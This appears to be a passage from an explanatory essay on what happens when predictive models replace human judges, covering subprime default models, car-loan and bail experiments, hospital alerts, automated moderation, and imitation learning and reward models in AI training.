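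The pool of borrowers then gets riskier, although their files look the same. Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and down payment. Eighty of them have a 10% chance of default, and the other 20 have a 50% chance. A careful loan officer would notice the riskier 20 and screen them out, leaving a default rate of 10%. Without that screening the rate rises to 18%, but a model fitted to the screened loans still predicts 10%.

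Rajan and colleagues could not observe soft information, so they looked for signs of it in interest rates. Their data covered over 90% of securitised subprime loans, and they analysed the loans made for first-time home purchases. A borrower's credit score and loan-to-value ratio (the loan's size relative to the house's value) explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and 50% in 2006. Rates also became more uniform among borrowers with the same score, and this happened faster at low scores, where a loan officer's judgement should matter most. In the published version, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) also report that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation grew.

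### How far the predictions fell short

For the main test in the 2009 draft, Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was relatively low. Its inputs included the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate and type of loan, with separate weights for borrowers who documented their income and those who didn't. Rajan and colleagues then used the model to predict which later loans would default within two years.

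| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Shortfall as a share of actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 77% |

Borrowers' average credit score rose from 603 in 2000 to 639 in 2004, which helps explain why predicted defaults halved between 2001 and 2004. Actual defaults fell much less and then rose steeply.

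The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and large loans relative to the value of the house. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, it underpredicted defaults on 2006 loans by 20 percentage points for borrowers with little or no documentation and by 10 points for those with full documentation. This difference fits their theory, because a loan officer has more to find out about someone who has not documented an income. However, the two groups' errors were about the same for loans from 2001 and 2002, when securitisation was already well above its earlier level.

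As a check, they predicted defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation took off, using only loans from earlier years. The errors averaged about one percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Why they call it a Lucas critique

Lucas argued that a fitted relationship can break down when a new policy changes how people behave. In credit models, this relationship links a borrower's documents to the risk of default. It changed because securitisation gave lenders a reason to screen less, and it would have changed even if borrowers behaved as before. This is a broader use of Lucas's argument, which mainly concerned expectations, but the consequence for a forecaster is the same.

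More data can make such a model worse. Rajan and colleagues point out that a longer history mixes years of careful and careless screening, which hides the change in screening. They also worried about the international banking rules known as Basel II, which set the capital a bank must hold partly by its loans' predicted default rates. A bank that knows the formula can undermine the rule by making risky loans that the model rates as safe.

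In Rajan and colleagues' theory, investors understand all this and pay less for the loans. Rating agencies apparently did not adjust in time. The safest slices of a mortgage security have a cushion because other investors take the first losses. For loans from 2005 and 2006, Rajan and colleagues found at best a weak relationship between the size of this cushion and how badly their model underestimated defaults. Standard & Poor's raised its default predictions for loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, after the market had fallen.

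The study has two weaknesses as evidence for the soft-information theory. It has no figures on how much each lender securitised, so it relies on a market-wide trend, and other things changed in the same years. It also covers only securitised loans, even in the early period. According to the theory, lenders screened those early loans carefully because they might have had to keep them, but the data contain no kept loans for comparison.

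Rajan and colleagues tested some alternative explanations. One was that cheaper funding led lenders to accept riskier borrowers. Lenders would then have charged a wider range of interest rates, but the range narrowed. Another was that borrowers inflated their credit scores, which should then have dropped soon after the loan. But such drops were more common among people with high scores, for whom the model's errors were smaller.

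Some of the documents were false. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, found that sellers misreported the borrower's housing equity in 7 to 14% of loans, and that these loans defaulted 70% more often than similar ones. A model given a false loan-to-value ratio will underestimate the risk even if the true ratio still predicts default as well as before.

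### House prices

In *Mortgage-Default Research and the Recent Foreclosure Crisis*, Foote and Willen (2017) put most of the blame on the failure to foresee how far house prices would fall. They argue that researchers understood default well.

The argument starts from home equity, the value of a house minus what the owner owes on it. Owners with positive equity who lose their jobs can sell the house and repay the loan, so they rarely default. When prices fall and the loan exceeds the value of the house, the same job loss often leads to default. A model can get this relationship right and still badly underestimate defaults if it uses a forecast of rising prices.

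Researchers could learn the relationship from earlier regional slumps, such as those in California and Massachusetts around 1990. Foote and Willen cite an August 2005 analysis in which the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated that investors in subprime loans would lose a little over 17% of their money if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years, a case it labelled "meltdown". In July 2008, J.P. Morgan also forecast losses of a little over 17%, for loans made in late 2005. Prices fell further than in Lehman's scenario, and J.P. Morgan's forecast eventually settled at about 23%.

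This is good evidence that some analysts knew how dangerous subprime loans were, but weaker evidence against a loss of soft information. By 2005, lenders had been securitising most subprime loans for several years, so recent loan records would already have reflected weaker screening. Lehman also forecast the total loss, which could be about right even if a model underestimated losses from borrowers without documentation and overestimated losses from others. Because house prices fell further than Lehman assumed, nobody can tell exactly how accurate its forecast relationship between prices and losses was.

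Rajan and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by giving their model the actual change in house prices in each state over the two years after the loan. This made little difference for loans from 2001 to 2004, as expected given rising prices, but a large difference for later loans.

| Version of the model | Underprediction, 2005 loans | Underprediction, 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted once, on 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 points | 25.5 points |
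| Refitted on all earlier loans | 8.3 points | 15.1 points |
| Refitted on all earlier loans, with actual house prices added | 4.9 points | 6.1 points | 

House prices therefore account for more than half of the refitted model's error on 2006 loans. The remaining 6.1 points could understate or overstate the effect of lost soft information. Refitting had already absorbed some of the effect of weaker screening, which would make the figure too low. But few of the earlier borrowers had lived through a fall in house prices, so the model may have underestimated how strongly people react to one, which would make the figure too high.

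Even the refitted model used data that no lender could have had at the time. It predicted defaults on 2006 loans from two years of repayments on 2005 loans, which nobody could have seen until 2007. A lender that replaces its loan officers faces the same delay and may make two years of bad loans before its records show the problem.

### Failure without securitisation

*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020), a working paper from the US bank regulator FDIC, found that default models remained unreliable after 2008, when private securitisation of mortgages almost disappeared. This suggests that securitisation was not the only cause of the problem. Kiefer and Mayock took millions of mortgages of all kinds from 2004 to 2016, fitted a model to each year's loans, and used it to predict the total number of defaults in each of the other years.

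Kiefer and Mayock found that a logistic regression fitted to home-purchase loans from 2006 underpredicted defaults on 2007 loans by 37%, while one fitted to 2007 loans overpredicted defaults on 2015 loans by 363%. When they gave the models the actual later house prices, interest rates and unemployment rates, the 37% error fell to 12%, but a model fitted to 2009 loans still overpredicted defaults on 2015 loans by 42%.

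The models did better when conditions were steady. One fitted to 2012 loans, using no later data, predicted the number of defaults to within 20% in each of the next four years.

Kiefer and Mayock think the link between a borrower's file and later events, such as losing a job, changes with the economy. Their results show that a default model can fail without a securitisation boom, but not that securitisation was harmless in the early 2000s. Screening may even have contributed to the later errors. Lenders became much stricter after the crisis, and if they also checked borrowers more carefully, the same credit score would have meant a lower risk than before.

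Kiefer and Mayock also describe a study by An and colleagues (2012), whose model, fitted to fixed-rate subprime loans from 2003, underpredicted defaults on 2006 loans by roughly 40%. That is close to the 45% shortfall of Rajan and colleagues' refitted model for the same year. The study confirms that the failure was large but doesn't identify the cause, because weaker screening and falling house prices would both make a model underpredict defaults.

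The loss of soft information is the most convincing explanation for the errors on loans from 2003 and 2004, because those errors appeared while house prices were rising and were larger for borrowers with little documentation. The errors on 2001 and 2002 loans are harder to explain, since they were similar across documentation levels and the United States had a recession in 2001. For 2005 and 2006 loans, falling house prices probably caused most of the additional errors.

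### Machine learning and automated lending

A more flexible model did not solve the problem in the FDIC data. Kiefer and Mayock repeated their tests with a random forest of 2,000 decision trees, which can learn complicated relationships that a logistic regression misses. Its predictions for other years were typically worse, even when it was given the actual economic conditions of those years. Training on a mixture of good and bad years generally made the logistic regression more stable but did little for the random forest.

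These tests checked the predicted number of defaults, not how well the models ranked borrowers, so they are most relevant to lenders that use predicted risks to set interest rates or reserves.

The errors matter more as lenders automate more of their lending. Kiefer and Mayock expected nearly complete automation of some mortgage lending to become possible, partly because American regulators raised the limit below which a loan needs no full appraisal from $250,000 to $400,000 in 2019. Below that limit, software can estimate the house's value in place of an appraiser, who might have noticed a leaking roof but might also have inflated the value to help the sale go through.

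Evidence from China is more favourable to machine learning. Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?*, compared a financial technology company's models with traditional ones, using transaction data from May to September 2017. A change in the rules on shadow banking (lending outside the regular banks) then reduced lending and worsened credit conditions. The study found that the model combining machine learning with non-traditional data predicted losses and defaults better than the traditional models when this shock came.

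The different results may have more to do with data than with algorithms. Kiefer and Mayock gave both their models the same short list of mortgage features, and note that random forests tend to do best with many inputs, most of them irrelevant. The Chinese company had information that a traditional lender would not have used.

The Chinese comparison is also between models, so the better one may still have become less accurate than it was before the shock. The shock came from outside the company and tested how the models performed during a shortage of credit, not how a model trained on loan officers' decisions would perform once the loan officers were gone.

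## Trials and natural experiments comparing models with the people they replace

The invented bank could have tested its new lending rule at much lower cost. Suppose it had given the model a random half of the 2,000 applications and left the rest to its loan officers. The officers would have made 600 loans, with 29 defaults, and the model would have made 1,000 loans, with 149. The model would have made half as many bad loans as it did when it handled every application, and the bank would still have had loan officers who could take over.

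Write V(π) for the average outcome when policy π decides every case. An organisation that is thinking of replacing people needs to know

V(πf) − V(π0)

AUC and calibration compare predictions with outcomes under a single policy, so they cannot measure the difference in outcomes between two policies. Random assignment makes it possible to estimate that difference, because the mix of cases in the two groups differs only by chance. Researchers don't need to know what would have happened to a particular person under the other policy. They also don't need overlap in the old records, because the trial itself produces cases under both policies. In a natural experiment, an administrative rule or an accident assigns the cases, and researchers have to argue that the assignment was close to random.

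### Car loans

The best evidence in favour of replacement comes from a large American company that buys car loans from dealers, mostly loans to people with poor credit. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports an experiment that the company began in 2013, when it introduced software able to do the whole job of an underwriter, who decides whether to lend and on what terms. The company assigned each application at random, with equal probability, to the software or to a human underwriter. According to a 2021 presentation by Jansen and colleagues, the experiment covered about 2 million applications, which led to about 140,000 loans, roughly half from the software and half from the underwriters.

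The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% of the money invested. The software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative increase of 10.2%. Their default rate was also 1.6 points lower, a relative decrease of 6.8%, even though the software charged interest rates 0.44 points higher. About 59% of the loans had finished by the end of the study, mostly through default or early repayment, and their profits were calculated from actual payments. The figures for the rest include forecasts of later payments. These forecasts can't account for the software's advantage, which was 2.8 points on the finished loans and 2.5 points on the roughly 18,900 loans whose original term had run out.

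The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that the underwriters and the software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the software's stayed fairly steady. One would expect the opposite, because soft information should help people most with difficult applicants.

Pay may explain part of this. Indarte (2021), who discussed *Rise of the Machines* at a conference, notes that the underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. They had to outbid other lenders, and the company required a higher interest rate from high-risk borrowers whose loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Underwriters made unusually many loans to risky borrowers just below that threshold. On loans in that range, the software's profit advantage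 grew to 7.5 points, and its loans were 8 points less likely to default within three years. Some of the software's advantage therefore came from not earning commission, and the company might have gained part of it by changing how it paid its staff. Indarte suggests checking whether complex loans are also the easiest to manipulate, since the underwriters' poor results on them could reflect incentives as well as limited ability.

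Near the 125% line, the extra advantage in default rates was not reliably different from zero after 12 or 18 months. It became clear at 24 months and grew after that, so a one-year pilot would have missed it.

The data omit the applicants whom the underwriters and the software refused. Indarte wanted those applicants' characteristics to check that the assignment was really random, since the borrowers who got loans differ partly because the underwriters and the software chose them differently. The omission also makes it impossible to count the good customers each turned away. It matters less for comparing profit, since a refused applicant brings in nothing. The company had been lending for decades, so its software presumably learned from loans that its underwriters had approved. If so, selective labels did not stop the software from doing better than the underwriters.

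### Car loans in the pandemic

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) uses a natural experiment at the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen to study what happened to automated car lending when COVID-19 arrived. Both companies approve some applications automatically and pass others to a human analyst. The chance of automatic approval jumps at certain credit scores (720 at Nissan, 660 and 700 at Volkswagen). The study uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares borrowers just below and just above these cutoffs. A borrower with a score of 719 is much like one with 721, so a difference in their default rates should reflect how the lender made its decision.

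Among 179,968 loans for new cars near these scores, Khoei found no significant difference between automated and human decisions before the pandemic. That fits the earlier experiment, which found little difference for borrowers with good credit. For loans made after the pandemic began, automation raised the probability of default within 12 months by 3.6 percentage points, within 24 months by 9.1 and within 36 months by 14.3.

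The size of the last figure is hard to believe, because only 2.7% of the loans in the sample defaulted within 36 months. Crossing one of the lines changed the chance of automated approval by only about 8 percentage points. The method estimates the effect of automation by dividing the jump in defaults by the jump in automation, which multiplies any small error in the jump in defaults by more than ten. The direction of the effect is more credible, because human analysts approved smaller loans, for shorter periods and for a lower share of the car's value, while Khoei argues that the automated systems went on much as before.

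Khoei also compared lenders that fully automated underwriting with lenders that kept some human underwriters. After the pandemic began, loans from the fully automated lenders got worse relative to loans from the others, mainly among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores and large loans relative to the car's value. The software had done best with these kinds of borrowers in the earlier experiment. But the lenders chose their own methods, so other differences between them could have contributed.

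The pandemic's effect on these models was ordinary drift, but Khoei's results are relevant to replacement because they suggest that people adjust to drift faster than models do. The mixed lenders tried to send more applications to their analysts but managed only a modest increase, because the analysts had little time to spare and hiring more was slow. A lender that had dismissed its analysts years earlier would have found it even harder to move applications to human review.

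### Bail decisions

After an arrest, an American judge may have to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends largely on predicting what the defendant would do if released, so an algorithm might do it well. But court records show this behavior only for defendants whom judges released, which is the selective labels problem again. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used differences between judges to get around this problem in several years of New York City cases. Their main outcome was failure to return to court, which they call "crime" for short.

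The method works as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Find courts where chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose the lenient judges release 90 of every 100 and the strict ones 80.
2. Take the 90 defendants whom the lenient judges released. The records show which of them came back to court. Suppose 18 did not.
3. Have the algorithm rank these 90 by risk, and count the 10 riskiest as if they had gone to jail. Suppose 6 of the 10 had missed court. The other 80 then include 12 who missed it.
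4. Compare these 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released. If 15 of the strict judges' defendants missed court, the algorithm would have prevented three more failures with the same number of people in jail.

This comparison never requires guessing how a jailed defendant would have behaved, because the algorithm only jails more of the defendants whom the lenient judges released, and their outcomes are all on record. For the same reason, it can't test releasing anyone those judges jailed. Those 10 defendants stay in jail throughout, and the judges may have noticed something in court that isn't in the records and jailed them for it. The comparison is therefore between a strict judge and a lenient judge whose decisions an algorithm then tightens, and an algorithm working alone might do worse.

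The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm ranked every defendant, including those whom judges had jailed. The algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. To fill in the missing outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded features. Reject inference makes the same assumption, which fails badly at the invented bank. The comparison of judges gives some reason to think the error was smaller in New York, but it provides no evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judges would jail.

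This study simulated a policy, and no court released or jailed anyone on the algorithm's advice. A real court would probably keep its judges and show them a recommendation, and they may respond to more than the prediction. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright thinks this happened because a judge who followed a recommendation would take less of the blame if a released defendant committed a violent crime.

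### Trials of hospital alerts

Hospitals have run randomised trials of models that advise staff. One, in Cleveland between August and December 2019, tested the first version of Epic's sepsis score, which had done no better than chance at Michigan before doctors acted. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022, *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to ordinary sepsis care or to the same care with an alert. The alert flagged the patient's record and notified a pharmacist in the emergency department. For the 313 patients in ordinary care, the system recorded the time of each alert but did not show it to staff (ContagionLive, *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*).

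| | Ordinary care (313 patients) | Care with alert (285 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of the first 28 | 22.5 | 24.1 |

The two groups received antibiotics and intravenous fluids at similar rates, so the alert seems to have sped up treatment without adding to it.

This result is surprising, given how poorly the score did in Michigan. One possible explanation is that a late alert can still be useful. A doctor may already suspect sepsis when the flag appears, but the pharmacist doesn't know that, and the message may get the drug to the patient sooner. The trial tested the score and the pharmacist's message together, so it can't show how much the prediction contributed. The trial was also small, and 1.6 days is a large gain from antibiotics that came 42 minutes sooner, so the result should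 be confirmed at a second hospital.

The CONCERN trial was about a hundred times larger. A nurse who senses that something is wrong with a patient tends to check on them more often and write more notes, and the trial's model uses this behaviour to calculate an hourly risk score that the whole care team can see. The researchers randomised hospital units instead of patients because staff who see scores for some of their patients may start to treat the others differently, which would make a comparison within one ward less reliable.

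The trial covered 74 units in two health systems and 60,893 hospital stays. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with the score, compared with 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death per 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower in the units with the score (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%), according to a summary by Liu.

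CONCERN would be poorly suited to replacing nurses because its inputs are their decisions. Sarah Rossetti, who led the trial, says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without them. If a hospital switched to a fixed schedule of checks, or had sensors take the readings, an extra visit at 3 a.m. would no longer mean that a nurse was worried. The model would then lose its signal, just as a missing test result stops being informative when every patient gets the test.

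Neither trial tested full replacement. Staff in both could ignore the model and often had their own reasons to act, so V(πf) in these trials is the value of a doctor or nurse who has the model's score. Adding a score does not always improve on ordinary care. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision-Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes a warning score at two Duke University hospitals that produced 175,357 alerts in a year. Nurses ignored 86% of them, and the score had no clear effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. The paper also lists a trial that introduced a digital warning system to hospital wards in stages and found no change in deaths, length of stay or admissions to intensive care.

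### People who know the rule

Unlike the patients in these trials, borrowers have a reason to change their behaviour to get a better score, and lenders in developing countries increasingly judge them by how they use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, studied how people respond to being judged this way in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built an app, modelled on digital credit apps, that recorded phone use and paid rewards.

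The researchers first measured how hard each kind of behaviour is to change by offering randomly chosen participants money to do particular things, such as making more calls in a week or receiving fewer texts. People found it easier to change their outgoing calls and texts than their incoming ones. Texts, which are cheap, changed more than calls. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of a person's calls varies, were harder to change than simple averages.

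These costs matter because they differ between people. Suppose a scoring rule adds β points for each extra daily text, and s extra texts cost a person the equivalent of (c/2)s² points in money and trouble. The person gains most by sending

s = β/c

extra texts. With β = 2, someone with c = 2 sends one extra text and gains two points, while someone with c = 0.5 sends four and gains eight. Neither has become richer or more likely to repay. If everybody gained the same amount, the lender could subtract it, but here the new scores partly measure who finds texting easy.

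Björkegren and colleagues used the measured costs to build a model with weights chosen to fit best after people have responded to them, rather than to fit past behaviour as an ordinary regression does. Their model relies less on behaviour that is easy to fake, so it fits the original data less well.

The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for instance, that they had a high income. They told only some participants how the rule worked. Revealing the rule reduced the performance of standard models by 23% on average, and that of the new model by about 8%.

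This is direct evidence for Lucas's mechanism in individuals. People learned a rule and changed their behavior, and the old relationship between phone use and income weakened. The evidence is less informative about lending, because nobody borrowed or defaulted. The experiment also compared one scoring rule with another, so it doesn't show whether people would have found a human loan officer harder to fool.

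### YouTube without its reviewers

Organisations rarely remove most of their human decision-makers at once, but YouTube came close in March 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its content reviewers out of their offices. Until then, software had flagged videos that might break the rules, and people had usually decided whether to remove them. During the pandemic, YouTube let the software remove many more videos on its own, and it published figures on the results.

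| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals by uploaders | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

Uploaders appealed a little under 3% of removals, about the same share as before, but they were twice as likely to win. This is good evidence that the software made more mistakes than the old combination of software and people, though it doesn't give the error rate. That rate may be higher than the 1.4% of removed videos that were reinstated, because most uploaders never appealed and some of them may have had good grounds to.

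YouTube had also changed its standards. It said it had to choose between removing too much and too little, and chose to remove too much where mistakes could be most dangerous. Removals for suspected violent extremism and for harm to children more than tripled. Some of the extra errors therefore came from the stricter standards, which would have caused more wrong removals even with reviewers present. The figures also leave out the harmful videos the software missed, so they can't show whether viewers were better or worse off.

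YouTube began bringing human reviewers back into these decisions later in 2020. It knew about the mistakes mainly because people still judged the appeals. If software had judged the appeals too, it might have upheld its own errors, and the share of successful appeals could have fallen even as removals became less accurate.

### Thresholds that keep moving

Randomised trials are slow, and a hospital may update its model several times before one finishes. A hospital that follows a strict threshold can instead use a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above and just below the threshold, as Khoei did with credit scores.

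The comparison gets harder when the hospital keeps changing its model or threshold. If the threshold is 10% in January and 18% in June, a patient at 15% gets treatment in January but not in June. Each update may also depend on what happened to earlier patients. One patient's treatment can then affect whether a later patient gets any, which the usual method assumes doesn't happen.

Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, extend the design to this case. They calculate the score each patient would have received under every version of the model and threshold used so far. Two patients with similar scores under all the versions are alike in every respect the hospital's decisions have taken into account. If only one of them was treated, because they arrived at different times, the difference in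 their outcomes is evidence of the treatment's effect.

Thousands of scores per patient are too many to use directly, but successive versions usually resemble each other, so a few numbers can summarise most of the information. The researchers fit one curve relating these numbers to outcomes for treated patients and another for untreated patients. They use the curves to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment, then average the predictions, giving the most weight to patients whose current score is close to the threshold.

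In one test on simulated patients, a prevention programme had room for only 30% of them, so the threshold rose from 10% to about 18%. The method estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19.3 to 28.8), and the true figure was 24.7. In another test, it estimated that a drug lowered cholesterol by 2.04 mg/dL. The true figure was 1.74, which was also within the margin of error. The results are encouraging, but a simulation can't show how well the method works on real hospital records.

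The method requires the hospital to keep every old version of its model and to follow the threshold strictly. It also assumes that a patient's outcome depends only on that patient's own treatment, which would be false if extra referrals overcrowded a clinic.

A system that has fully replaced its doctors can easily meet the second condition. When a threshold alone decides who is treated, there is no overlap in the usual sense, but comparing patients just above and below it still gives some evidence about the treatment's effect, though only for patients near the threshold. The invented hospital has no such patients, so it could not make this comparison. The design also measures the effect of the treatment, not whether the model chooses patients better than the doctors did.

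### Why some replacements work

The car-loan result is consistent with the proofs about harmful models, which allow for a model that improves outcomes. A new policy helps whenever it moves loans or treatment towards the people who benefit most from them. But the theory also gives several reasons to expect harm, so the car lender's success needs explaining.

Time is one possible explanation. The sepsis trial lasted five months and followed patients for 28 days, which was too short for retraining to contaminate anything. The car-loan data cover more than six years, but the company kept its underwriters working alongside the software, although it gave the software a larger share of the loans near the end. The underwriters' loans served as a very large holdout set, whether or not the company intended this. Any new version of the software could learn from loans that people had approved, and comparing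 its results with theirs would have revealed any decline. The experiment therefore tested the software's decisions, not the effects of removing the underwriters. Khoei's study offers some evidence that the advantage can disappear when conditions change. None of these studies tested whether it would also fade after years of retraining on the software's own decisions, so that remains conjecture.

Complete records help in hospitals, but they can't explain the car-loan result, because nobody knows how the refused applicants would have behaved. Random assignment made the comparison fair without that information, but the software still learned from data that lacked it.

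Having people handle unusual cases probably matters too. Doctors and nurses made every decision in the two hospital trials, and YouTube's reviewers corrected at least 161,000 mistakes in three months. Khoei's comparison of mixed and fully automated lenders comes closest to testing whether this matters and also suggests that it does, but none of these studies randomly assigned some systems to have human help with exceptions and others to go without.

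The explanation with the most direct support is that the underwriters were not very good at this job. They worked from forms that dealers sent them, competed for each loan and earned money for every contract, and their results were worst at the line where those incentives were strongest. A loan officer who keeps the loans on the bank's own books and knows which local employer is hiring might be much harder to outperform, but the car-loan experiment can't settle that. Indarte raised the same doubt about small-business lending, where soft information counts for more.

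## Learned judges in place of human raters in AI training

AI developers also replace human judgement with a model's, often within a single training run. They show people pairs of outputs from an AI system, ask which is better, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the answers. The reward model then scores the system's outputs for the rest of its training. Here the raters' judgement is the historical policy, and the reward model's scoring replaces it.

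The raters judged the outputs of one version of the system. Training then pushes the system towards outputs that score higher, and these eventually stop resembling anything the raters saw. Robotics researchers had already studied a simpler form of this problem in machines that copy an expert.

### Why a copy drifts off course

In imitation learning, a car's software might learn to steer from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost nothing about what to do at the edge. If the software makes a small mistake and drifts there, it will probably make another. The recordings lack overlap, like the records of a hospital that treated every asthmatic patient and so has no untreated ones to compare.

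Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a drive has T steps, and the software errs with probability ε at each step while it is still in situations the driver would have met. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is then at most ε. In the worst case it never recovers, so the mistake spoils that step and every later one. Adding up the possible damage gives

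ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

This is at most T²ε, the usual form of the bound. With an error rate of 0.1%, a drive of 100 steps could have about 5 bad steps, and a drive of 200 steps about 20. If mistakes did not lead to more mistakes, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. Testing on more recordings of the driver would show only the 0.1% error rate.

Some tasks really do behave like this. Suppose a model continues a row of alternating black and white tiles by looking at the last tile and choosing the other colour, and it gets this wrong 1% of the time. One slip puts every later tile out of step until another slip happens to correct it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the expected number of errors in a case of this kind:

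T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2

That is about 0.5 wrong tiles in a row of 10, 1.9 in a row of 20 and 29 in a row of 100.

### Asking the teacher again

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train the software on recordings of the driver.
2. Let the software drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the driver what the right action would have been in each of them.
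4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

The software now learns how to get back from the edge of the lane. If its error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, it makes at most uTε more bad steps than the driver over a drive of T steps, where u is the most extra bad steps that one mistake can cause if the driver takes over straight afterwards. The proof replaces the driver with the software one step at a time, and each of the T replacements adds at most uε. If u is 3, the error rate of 0.1% leads to at most 0.3 extra bad steps in 100 and 0.6 in 200. But if a single mistake can send the car off a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

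DAgger retrains on all the data collected so far, as the hypothetical hospital did when it pooled its records and settled into a stable but worse pattern of care. But the hospital's new records covered only what followed from the model's decisions, while DAgger adds judgements from the teacher, here the driver, about situations the teacher would never have got into.

*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates the value of better-chosen labels from the value of more labels. It trained a robot to retrieve objects from clutter and tested it on 511 scenes.

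| Situations the teacher labelled | Labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| The teacher's own | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| The robot's | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Both, after three rounds of DAgger | 111,555 | 90.7% |

Labels on situations the robot itself encountered produced better results than four times as many labels on situations the teacher encountered. Most of DAgger's gain came in the first round, which raised the score to 87.1%.

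### What later theory changed

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the quadratic growth had made researchers too pessimistic about plain copying, which they had for years expected to fail on long tasks. The paper studied copying with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more when it gives less probability to the expert's actual choice.

The older argument estimates the error rate per step and then multiplies it twice by the task's length, T. Foster and colleagues consider whole demonstrations instead. A long demonstration has more places where a wrong copy would differ from the expert, so a copy that fits many of them will rarely depart from the expert at any step. If it departs in 1% of runs, and each departure ruins the entire run, the average loss is at most 0.01T, which grows in proportion to T. Foster and colleagues proved that, without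 further assumptions, asking the expert for new labels cannot improve on this.

The result holds only if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the copy uses one rule throughout the task. If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth can return. The type of model must also be able to represent the expert exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when it can't, a text model trained to predict the next word gets worse as its outputs get longer. Soft information creates the same difficulty, because software that lacks something the driver could see cannot reproduce the driver's decisions.

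*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives a worse result than the original bound. It finds that errors can grow exponentially with task length when actions vary smoothly, like the angle of a steering wheel, even if the system being steered is stable. Expert data that cover a wide enough range of situations prevent this. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) finds that asking again has a further advantage when the expert makes mistakes, because the learner can avoid training on demonstrations spoiled by an early error.

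The square of the task length is therefore a worst case for one kind of analysis. Fresh labels are most likely to help when the copy lacks information or the teacher is unreliable, and both conditions are common when the teachers are people.

### Fitting a reward model

A reward model copies the raters' judgement of what someone else did. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this method to train software to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. The reward model gives each clip a score, r, and predicts the choice from the two scores:

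P(rater prefers clip 1) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

If the model scores two clips 2 and 1, it predicts a 73% chance that the rater prefers the first. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Meanwhile, the software learns by trial and error to behave in ways that raise its score. Raters had to judge less than 1% of what it did. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, although nobody had written a scoring formula for backflips.

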